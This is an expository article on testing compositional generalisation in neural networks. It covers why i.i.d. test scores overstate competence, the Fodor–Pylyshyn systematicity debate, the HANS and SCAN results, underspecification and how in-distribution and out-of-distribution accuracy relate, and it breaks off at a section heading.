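# Testing language models on new combinations of familiar parts, and why ordinary test sets overstate competence

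## Test sets, distributions and compositionality

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. A person who knows the words "kettle", "under" and "piano" can understand a sentence that combines them, even if they have never heard the words together. Researchers want to know whether neural networks, the trainable programs behind today's language models, can do the same. A network that has learned the rules of its task should handle combinations absent from its training data, but the usual way of scoring networks does little to distinguish it from one that has learned something looser and may fail on them.

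Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued over this question in the late 1980s, and much of the vocabulary of today's tests comes from that dispute.

### What a held-out score guarantees

A neural network learns from examples, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are close to the correct ones. The examples used in training make up the training set. The developer keeps other examples back as a test set and, after training, counts how many the network gets right.

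Most developers create training and test sets with a random split, shuffling the examples they have collected and setting a fraction aside for testing. In one experiment in *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) split 20,910 short commands this way, using 80% for training and 20% for testing.

A distribution is the set of all possible items and the probability of each. If the data is split at random, we can reasonably assume that training and test items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that drawing one item does not change the probability of drawing any other, and "identically distributed" means that every item comes from the same distribution.

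Under that assumption a test score carries a real guarantee. Call a network's true accuracy the probability that it gets the next item right, when that item comes from the same distribution. The test score estimates this number. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far off the estimate is likely to be for a test set of n items:

P(|test accuracy − true accuracy| > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

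For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives 2ne² = ln 40, or about 3.69. With n = 1,000, the margin e is the square root of 3.69/2,000, or about 0.043. So a network that scores 90% on 1,000 test items very probably has a true accuracy between 85.7% and 94.3%. With 10,000 items, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points.

The inequality holds for any network and any task if the test items are drawn independently and the developer chose the network without looking at them. But "true accuracy" here means accuracy on the distribution that the test items came from. The inequality doesn't cover items from other distributions or how the network reaches its answers. A network that relies on a shortcut, a rule that happens to work on this distribution, can score the same as one that has learned the intended rule.

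Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference answer symbol for symbol. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so it determines things like a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Hoeffding's margin applies to only one trained network. Using the same training recipe with another seed produces another network with its own true accuracy, so it is worth repeating the training, as Lake and Baroni did five times for each network design.

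### Tests outside the training distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses items from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in a stated way. Twelve-word sentences are out of distribution for a network trained only on sentences of up to eight words, but not for one trained on sentences of up to twenty. We therefore can't tell whether a test set is out of distribution without knowing about the training data. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that the same applies to combinations, because we can't judge whether a model recombines parts systematically without knowing what the parts are and which contexts they appeared in during training.

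It is fairly easy to tell whether a test item is new to a small network with a single training file. It is harder for a commercial language model, which learns in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task or a style of answering. In reinforcement-learning post-training, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Each stage has its own data, so an item that is new relative to the fine-tuning set may have appeared in the pretraining text. Many of these models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

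### New combinations of familiar parts

Training and test distributions can differ in many ways, such as topic or spelling. A test of compositional generalisation keeps the elements the same and changes how they combine. Lake and Baroni illustrate this with an invented verb, "to dax". A person who learns what it means can immediately follow "dax twice" or "sing and dax".

The elements in such a test, such as "dax" and "twice", are called atoms, and a particular combination of them, such as "dax twice", is called a compound. An atom can also be a grammar rule, a function or a skill. For the test to be fair, each atom must be familiar from training, and the compound must be absent from it. If someone fails at "dax twice" because they don't know the word "twice", the failure isn't evidence about their ability to combine atoms.

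This draws on the principle of compositionality, a thesis in the philosophy of language. Szabó's *The Case for Compositionality* (2008) gives a standard version, in which the meaning of a complex expression depends on what its parts mean and how they are put together. Szabó adds that people who invoke the principle always understand a tacit "that's all" at the end, meaning that nothing else may contribute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), most contemporary work in semantics presupposes the principle, and its supporters point out that people understand a huge number of complex expressions the first time they meet them.

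The principle of compositionality is weaker than it looks because it does not specify what the parts are. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality*, the meaning of "the kitten sleeps quietly" comes from the meanings of "the kitten" and "sleeps quietly". An analyst could treat "sleeps" as a single unit or divide it into "sleep" plus present tense, and either analysis would satisfy the principle. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, describe the extreme case, in which someone treats every expression as one indivisible part with its own meaning. This amounts to memorising the language, but it formally satisfies the principle. They conclude that the principle is empty without a theory of syntax and of meaning.

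They raise a second difficulty that matters more for testing. The principle is about languages, and it does not settle what would make a speaker or a model compositional. Anyone who builds a test therefore has to decide what counts as an atom and what behaviour counts as combining atoms properly.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn moved the discussion from languages to minds. They criticised connectionism, the programme of explaining thought by networks of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. They defended the older "classical" view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as in a conventional computer.

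One traditional argument for the classical view starts from productivity, the capacity to handle inputs longer or more deeply nested than any seen before. A finite mind can understand indefinitely many sentences only if it builds their meanings out of parts. Some connectionists replied that no actual person understands indefinitely many sentences, citing the trouble everyone has with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this a poor reply, because people easily follow other nested sentences ("this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat…"). Still, they set productivity aside and argued from a premise they thought nobody could plausibly deny.

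That premise is systematicity, which means that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Someone could learn from the book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still be unable to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is learned separately. Unlike grammar, vocabulary is learned this way, and knowing "cat" doesn't help someone learn "deciduous conifer".

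If sentences consist of words and phrases, and "John" and "the girl" are phrases of the same type, then anyone who has the rule for "John loves the girl" also has the rule for "the girl loves John". The words must also mean roughly the same thing in both sentences, a requirement called compositionality. Idioms are not compositional and, as the argument predicts, knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help with "kicked the bucket". Thought is systematic too, because nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John. Mental representations, like sentences, must therefore have parts that can change places. Fodor and Pylyshyn understood connectionist representations to have no such parts, so they concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network.

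Their example is a network that represents John's loving the girl by switching on three units, "John-as-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-as-patient", where the patient is the one being loved. To represent the girl's loving John, the network needs a different unit, "John-as-patient", which is no more related to "John-as-agent" than to "has-a-handle". Someone could wire or train the network to represent both, but could just as easily produce a network that represents only one, so the theory does not explain why human minds are never limited in this way.

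Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is therefore about explanation, and it is compatible with networks that behave systematically. They also accepted that a brain made of connected units might run a classical symbol system, in which case connectionism would describe the hardware.

### The connectionist replies

Paul Smolensky set out to show that a network can hold structured representations without becoming a classical machine. He reports in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His method separates fillers (John, the girl) from roles (agent, patient), which the agent-and-patient units above combine. Each filler and each role gets its own pattern of activity, a list of numbers. The network binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's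 pattern, which yields a grid. It then adds the grids to represent the whole sentence.

A toy example with invented numbers shows that the parts are preserved. It represents John as (1, 2), the girl as (3, 1), the agent role as (1, 1) and the patient role as (1, −1), and omits the verb.

| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John bound to agent | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| The girl bound to patient | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
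| Sum: John loves the girl | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Sum with the roles exchanged: the girl loves John | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

We can find the agent in the first sentence by multiplying each row of its sum by the agent pattern, adding the products, and halving the total, because the agent pattern has a squared length of 2. The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the pattern for John. Both sentences use this same pattern for John, but their sums differ. Smolensky states in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* that exact recovery requires the role patterns to be linearly independent, meaning that no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the others. As a structure fills more roles, linear independence becomes impossible and the representation gradually degrades.

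Smolensky did not want networks that merely run symbolic programs. He wrote that these might be faster and more tolerant of faulty hardware, but would be just as brittle as other symbolic AI. Fodor, Pylyshyn and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that the summed grid does not contain John as a component that can cause anything, so it cannot explain systematicity as a classical symbol would. The construction still seems enough to show that a network can represent structure, but Smolensky built it by hand. Present-day tests concern learning from examples, and he acknowledged that the learning methods of the time did not look powerful enough for a network to find such representations that way.

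Other connectionists did train networks on sentences, and offered success on new sentences as evidence of systematicity. The computer scientist Robert Hadley asked how new those sentences were. In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (1992), he divided systematicity into grades based on what the training set had contained. He restated the scheme in a 1994 article, and researchers still use it.

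- **Weak systematicity.** The training set shows every word in every grammatical position it can occupy, and only the combinations in the test are new. After "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", the network handles "Mary loves John".
- **Quasi-systematicity.** The network can also handle sentences inside other sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", as long as a simple training sentence like "Jane saw Tom" has already shown each word in its position.
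- **Strong systematicity.** The network handles a word in a position where the training set never showed it.

Hadley argued that people reach the strong grade early. A child whose mother points and says "this is an otter" may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, though she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence. Following "dax twice" after seeing "dax" only on its own is the same kind of generalization.

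The networks that Hadley examined had shown much less. Mark St. John and James McClelland had generated all 2,000 active and passive sentences that ten nouns and ten verbs allow in a stripped-down English. They trained a network on 1,750 of them, and it interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. Hadley inferred that they had picked the 250 at random, and calculated that the training set almost certainly contained every noun and verb in every position it could fill. Each word fills any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so the training set would lack it there only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely improbable under random selection. The 97% score was therefore evidence of only weak systematicity.

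The same reasoning applies to any random split of a small language that leaves most sentences in the training set. The test sentences contain new combinations of words but almost never put a word in a new position. Vegner and colleagues suspect that Lake and Baroni's random split, too, tests only weak systematicity. They also conjecture that a weakly systematic model cannot be productive, because a sentence longer than any in training must put at least one word in a position where the model has never seen it.

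In *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism*, Phillips found no clear demonstration of strong systematicity in the connectionist models of the early 1990s, although those models did generalise over structured material. *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Hebbian Connectionist Learning* describes a later network that did achieve it, assigning correct meanings to new sentences with words in positions they had not occupied in training.

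Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a claim about representations inside the mind. Hadley's grades shifted the dispute to behaviour, which nearly all later tests also concern. Vegner and colleagues warn against conflating the two. If a model passes a test that truly requires strong systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has structured representations, but confirming this means examining the model's internals. If the model fails, it may lack such representations, or have them but be unable to use them on that task.

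## How a test drawn from the training distribution overstates competence

Suppose a network has to read a sentence and name whoever performs the action. In its data, 98% of the sentences are active, like "the dog chased the cat", and 2% are passive, like "the cat was chased by the dog". A network that has learned the grammar answers "dog" in both cases. But a simpler rule, "name the first noun", gives the right answer for every active sentence and the wrong answer for every passive one.

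A developer who splits this data at random gets about 2% passives in both the training set and the test set. A network that always names the first noun will score about 98% on the test set and 0% on the passives in it. A test set of 1,000 sentences contains about 20 passives, so failing all of them lowers the score by about two points.

The 98% is a sound estimate of accuracy on further sentences from the same source, but it is misleading as evidence that the network can work out who did what to whom. Scoring the passives separately would expose the problem, but 20 passives give only a crude measurement, with a Hoeffding 95% margin of about 30 points. Reducing the margin to 4.3 points takes 1,000 passives, which would require about 50,000 randomly sampled test sentences.

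The ordinary score can also favour the wrong network. Suppose that another network has learned the grammar but slips on 3% of sentences, active and passive alike. The expected scores depend on how many passives the test contains:

| Share of passives in the test | Network that names the first noun | Network that knows the grammar but slips |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (random split) | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 90% | 97% |
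| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 100% | 0% | 97% |

The first-noun network scores one point higher on the random test set, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring network would discard the one that learned the grammar.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar structure. The correct label depends on an object's shape, and shape alone predicts it about 85% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 98% of the training items but only 2% of the OOD test items. A model trained in the ordinary way reached nearly 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% on the OOD test, while a model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both. A model using only colour would have scored 2% on the OOD test, so the trained model must have used shape somewhat, though far too little. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal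 Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with photographs of trucks and buses. When the share of white trucks in the training data rose from 75% to 90%, truck detection improved by 4.2% on data with the same bias and fell by 21% on an unbiased test set.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, called many such failures "shortcut learning". They sort decision rules into nested sets: some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also work on an i.i.d. test set, and only a few of those also work on out-of-distribution tests. The rule the designers intended is among those few. An i.i.d. test can therefore expose a network that has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

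Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A simple network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned the positions. The training pictures contained no evidence that shape was what mattered. The sentence example is slightly less extreme, since 2% of the training sentences contradict the shortcut and a network could learn from them. Researchers closely studied whether real networks do learn from such rare counterexamples in one language task.

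### HANS and the word-overlap shortcuts

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. A standard dataset for it, MNLI, has 392,702 training examples, each labeled "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis), "contradiction" or "neutral". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019) suspected that models scored well on MNLI partly by using three shortcuts based on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. They counted the MNLI training examples that support each shortcut and those that contradict it.

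| Shortcut | Assumption | A pair on which it fails | Examples for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise implies any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | The premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | The premise implies any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

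When they apply, the lexical overlap shortcut is right about 89% of the time and the other two about 95% of the time. Of the 261 counterexamples to lexical overlap, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could get these right with another shortcut based on the word "not".

McCoy and colleagues then built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which each shortcut is right half the time. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not succeed by rejecting absurd sentences. Where an example depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in every construction the example needs.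 The parts were therefore familiar, as a fair test of new combinations requires.

They trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence. BERT, then among the best language models, had first learned from a large body of text. On the HANS examples where the shortcuts give the right answer, all four scored 93% or more. The other half looked very different, although guessing would have scored 50%:

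| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, lexical overlap fails | HANS, subsequence fails | HANS, constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT scored 0% on the simplest type of example, in which the subject and object change places. It answered that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". These two sentences differ in the same way as Fodor and Pylyshyn's pair about John and the girl, and a model that takes each to imply the other is not using word order to distinguish them.

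The test could have been at fault, so McCoy and colleagues gave part of it to people. Three linguists averaged 97%. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that an earlier study found for the same population on MNLI, so HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), while the models made almost all their errors on the non-entailment examples. This difference is better evidence of a shortcut than the models' low scores alone.

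The models were capable of the task. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples of the HANS types to the training set, BERT scored 100% in all six parts of HANS. But it may not have learned the grammar. When they left some types out of the added examples and tested on those, BERT seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. It scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis, probably because the added data still included many passives that do not.

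### Equal scores from different rules

The HANS results for BERT came from one trained model. In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

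All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815. On HANS, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on examples where the subject and object change places, and from 4% to 76% on a type that uses prepositional phrases, such as "the judge behind the manager saw the doctors". The variation was concentrated in the examples where the lexical overlap shortcut fails. No model averaged more than 14% on the examples where the subsequence shortcut fails.

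A researcher who trained only one of these models could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it handles word order fairly well, depending on the random seed. The same problem affects tests of compositional generalisation. In an experiment by Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, cited by McCoy and colleagues, most of 5,000 recurrent networks (which read their input one item at a time) failed a compositional test, but a small number generalised well.

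D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, with no basis for preferring one. If developers choose a model only by its score on this held-out data, the one they get depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

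Underspecification differs from cases in which the shortcut scores higher than the intended rule, as in the simulation with shapes and colours. In those cases, repeated training should produce the same defect each time, and no amount of i.i.d. testing would favour the right model. With underspecification, a model that follows the intended rule may be among those that score equally well, but the developer cannot tell which one it is. A wide spread in results across random seeds therefore suggests underspecification, while uniform failure suggests that the shortcut scores higher on the data or that the model cannot learn the rule.

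D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also extended the language experiment by pretraining BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuning each version 20 times. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. HANS accuracy again varied widely, with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed, and a model's MNLI accuracy was a poor predictor of its HANS accuracy.

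### Larger models and longer training

These results are now dated. The largest BERT that D'Amour and colleagues trained had 340 million weights, and by 2022 there was already good evidence that somewhat larger models behaved differently. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared two sizes of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text. They fine-tuned each on MNLI and tested it on the lexical overlap part of HANS, after one pass through the training data and again after six. The figures are medians over six fine-tuning runs.

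| Model | Passes | MNLI | HANS, overlap gives right answer | HANS, overlap fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

After one pass through the training data, RoBERTa-large scored 1.9 points higher than RoBERTa-base on MNLI and more than 70 points higher on the examples where the shortcut fails. The ordinary test score hid both the base model's reliance on the shortcut and most of the large model's improvement.

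Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting the last column from the one before it. With longer training, the smaller BERT's score on this measure fell from 93.7 to 18.5, a large improvement. But after six passes its average over the two columns was about 53%, close to guessing. It had largely stopped using the shortcut without learning what to use instead. Only the large RoBERTa, with an average of 96%, can be said to have solved this part of HANS.

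They suggest that larger models learn more from rare examples, such as the MNLI examples that contradict lexical overlap, which make up less than 0.1% of the training set. As evidence, they found that the larger pretrained models were much better than the smaller ones at predicting improbable sentences but only slightly better at predicting probable ones. This finding fits the HANS results but doesn't establish their cause.

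Doing well on HANS also did not guarantee doing well on other tests of the same shortcut. PAWS is a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". The best model Bandel and colleagues tried, a large version of ELECTRA, scored above 92% on an ordinary test of whether two questions mean the same thing, but only 56.6% on PAWS.

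Newer models still use shortcuts of other kinds. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) examines how models that take both images and text use spurious correlations, which are features that tend to accompany the right answer without determining it. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.2 (11 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), on images involving various spurious correlations, then tested them on types left out of the fine-tuning. As the variety in the fine-tuning data grew, accuracy on the unseen types rose and accuracy on ordinary images fell. One possible explanation is that the models had relied on shortcuts for part of their accuracy on ordinary images. Both models are small by current standards, so the experiment shows that the problem persisted after BERT but not how much it affects the strongest models of 2026. A failure on HANS in 2019 isn't evidence about those models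 either.

### Out-of-distribution tests as a criterion

As results like these accumulated, some researchers began to argue that i.i.d. scores were the wrong target for the field. Linzen (2020) made this argument in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, when models had nearly caught up with people on the main language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for example, the leading model scored 88.9% and untrained human annotators scored 89.8%.

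Linzen traced part of the problem to how researchers collect data. They often pay crowdworkers to write a sentence that contradicts a given one, and a quick way to do this is to insert "not". The word therefore strongly predicts contradiction in the dataset, even though a sentence containing "not" can also follow from the given one, as "the man is not sleeping" follows from "the man is awake". When the dataset is split at random, the test set has the same correlation, so a model that has learned it gets credit for using it. Linzen adds that comparing such scores with human ones is arguably unfair, because the models have trained on hundreds of thousands of examples with the dataset's quirks and the people have seen none.

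Linzen proposed that experts write controlled test sets that define correct behaviour and are hard to solve by shortcuts. Linzen also argued that developers should not fine-tune on examples from the same benchmark, since it may have accidental regularities that nobody has noticed. Linzen wanted to keep leaderboards but have them report accuracy separately for each linguistic phenomenon. In the sentence example, a leaderboard would then show the 0% accuracy on passives alongside the 98% overall.

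Geirhos and colleagues also wanted OOD tests to become standard practice, and set out three conditions for a good one. The test distribution should clearly differ from the training distribution, the test should have a well-defined intended solution, and most current models should struggle with it. The last condition makes sense for directing research, but if researchers select a test because models fail it, we can learn from a low score that a weakness exists and very little about how common such weaknesses are.

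By 2022, researchers were using "out-of-distribution" to describe very different experiments. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues reviewed 449 papers containing 619 experiments on generalisation in language processing, and found no agreement on which kinds of generalisation matter or how to test them. They proposed describing every experiment along five axes.

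| Axis | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the researchers ran the test | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness |
| Generalisation type | What the model must generalise to | Compositional, structural, task, language, domain, robustness |
| Shift type | Which probabilities differ between the datasets | Covariate, label, full, assumed |
| Shift source | Where the difference comes from | Naturally occurring, partitioned natural data, generated shift, fully generated data |
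| Shift locus | Which stages the difference lies between | Training and test, fine-tuning and test, pretraining and training, pretraining and test |

Researchers with an "intrinsic" motivation want to know whether the model learned the task in the way its designers intended. In a covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. In a label shift the right answers change, and in a full shift both do. Researchers design most compositional tests to have a covariate shift, since "dax twice" should mean the same thing whether or not it appeared in training. HANS has a generated shift, because McCoy and colleagues produced the test sentences from templates while the training data came from people.

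The axes help compare claims. One team might train a small network from scratch on artificial commands, while another fine-tunes a large pretrained model on customer emails. Both may report compositional generalisation, but their tests differ in source and locus, and only the second team has to consider what the pretraining text contained.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, went further than Linzen. They call the i.i.d. framework "broken beyond repair" for generative AI, models that produce open-ended text or other content. One reason is that a conversation feeds a model's earlier outputs back into its later inputs, so the items are not independent. They also argue that there are so many possible texts that checking whether two sets share a distribution hardly makes sense. Above all, they think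 people want to know how these models handle tasks unlike anything the models have seen. They would exclude any test item that is too close to a training example, so their main worry is contamination, the presence of test items in the training data.

Sculley and colleagues conclude that the field should take its tests from AI competitions, which supply a stream of new tasks. All of them work or worked at Kaggle, a company that runs such competitions, so this remedy warrants some caution, but their criticism of i.i.d. testing doesn't depend on it. However, nobody can apply the ring without defining "too similar to a training example", and they leave both the measure of similarity and the cut-off open.

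### When the ordinary score is a good guide

Sculley and colleagues also explain why i.i.d. testing was so successful. If test items come from the training distribution, every correlation that held in training will hold in the test, so the score predicts performance even if no one works out which correlations reflect causes. Linzen complains about this same property, which is a strength or a weakness depending on what the score is for. A company whose sentences will always be 98% active may not care how the first-noun network gets its answers, because it will go on getting 98% of them right.

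An i.i.d. test is also better defined than an OOD test, because there is one training distribution and countless ways to depart from it. Whoever designs an OOD test has to choose among them, and success on one such test does not guarantee success on another. Heavy reuse of the same i.i.d. benchmarks also did not do the damage that many people expected. Sculley and colleagues report being surprised that models from the image benchmark ImageNet kept nearly the same ranking on newly collected images, although thousands of papers had used the original test set.

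The best evidence for the ordinary score comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and scored each on both an i.i.d. and an OOD test set. After they rescaled the accuracies to stretch out the ends of the range, the points for many pairs of datasets fell close to a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, i.i.d. accuracy accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the dataset. For models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Changing a model's size or training it for longer usually moved it along the line.

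The OOD scores were still lower than the i.i.d. scores, often substantially, so the line helps identify which model is better but not how well it will do. The line also failed in some cases, including Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images that may show breast cancer. Its OOD test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one.

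Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at Camelyon17 more closely. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions with higher i.i.d. accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. Because the i.i.d. scores varied little, the researchers also trained versions with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. This widened the range of scores and made the downward trend clear. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets.

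Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, the downward trends disappeared and left a vertical band, the pattern of underspecification, in which models with about the same i.i.d. score had very different OOD scores. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the correlation can turn negative when the training data contain errors and many features are irrelevant to the task.

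The two sets of findings are compatible if the size of the shift matters, as Teney and colleagues argue. In the sentence example, the first-noun network scores higher than the one that uses the grammar as long as passives make up less than 3% of the test, and lower beyond that. The published language results they reviewed fit this account. On three natural language inference benchmarks with severe shifts, the models with better i.i.d. scores did worse on the OOD tests, while question-answering tests with milder shifts showed the usual positive correlation between i.i.d. and OOD scores.

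Miller and colleagues worked with images, and none of their shifts held out particular combinations of familiar parts. A compositional split does this deliberately and can be severe, so there is little reason to assume that their straight line extends to it. This also affects model selection, because researchers commonly train several versions of a model and run the OOD test only on the one with the best i.i.d. score. Where the correlation between the two scores is negative, they will have discarded the versions that generalise best before the OOD test.

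## Choosing which kind of new combination to test

Anyone who builds a compositional test has to decide which combinations to keep out of the training data. The choice matters because a network may correctly put a familiar verb into a familiar pattern but still fail when sentences get longer or a phrase appears in a new place. Small artificial languages show this most clearly, since researchers know exactly what each network was trained on.

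### SCAN and its splits

Lake and Baroni randomly split 20,910 commands from SCAN, a miniature language for giving directions. A network reads a command and writes out the matching sequence of actions. The language has 13 words and six actions, and each command has exactly one right answer.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
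| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
| jump opposite left after walk twice | WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP |

"Opposite" means turning to face the other way before acting, "around" means acting after each of four turns, and "after" means carrying out the second half of the command first. A learner that works out a rule for each word can carry out every command in the language.

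Lake and Baroni trained 180 recurrent network designs, all tiny by today's standards, with one or two layers of at most 400 units. For each split, they report results for the design that did best on that split and the design that did best overall.

| Split | Training | Test | Best on this split | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | Up to 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% | 13.8% |
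| "Turn left" held out | "Turn left" only on its own | "Turn left" in longer commands | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "Jump" held out | "Jump" only on its own | "Jump" in longer commands | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The random split was easy even with far less training data. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the rest right. But the networks mostly had to join familiar phrases with "and" or "after". Even when training covered just 2% of the language, every phrase in the test commands that contained neither word (such as "jump opposite left twice") also appeared in the training set, eight times on average.

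In the length split, one test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions. The networks had seen both halves in training, but never together and never in a sequence that long. The best overall network succeeded almost only on the shortest test sequences, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions.

Scores on the two held-out commands differ by about 90 points, although the tests look alike. Lake and Baroni trace the difference to the output. The action LTURN is part of the right answer to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks saw plenty of evidence of where it goes in a sequence. JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump". The networks still made odd errors in the "turn left" test. A typical run made 45, all on commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could carry out "jump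 right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

### Objections to the "jump" split

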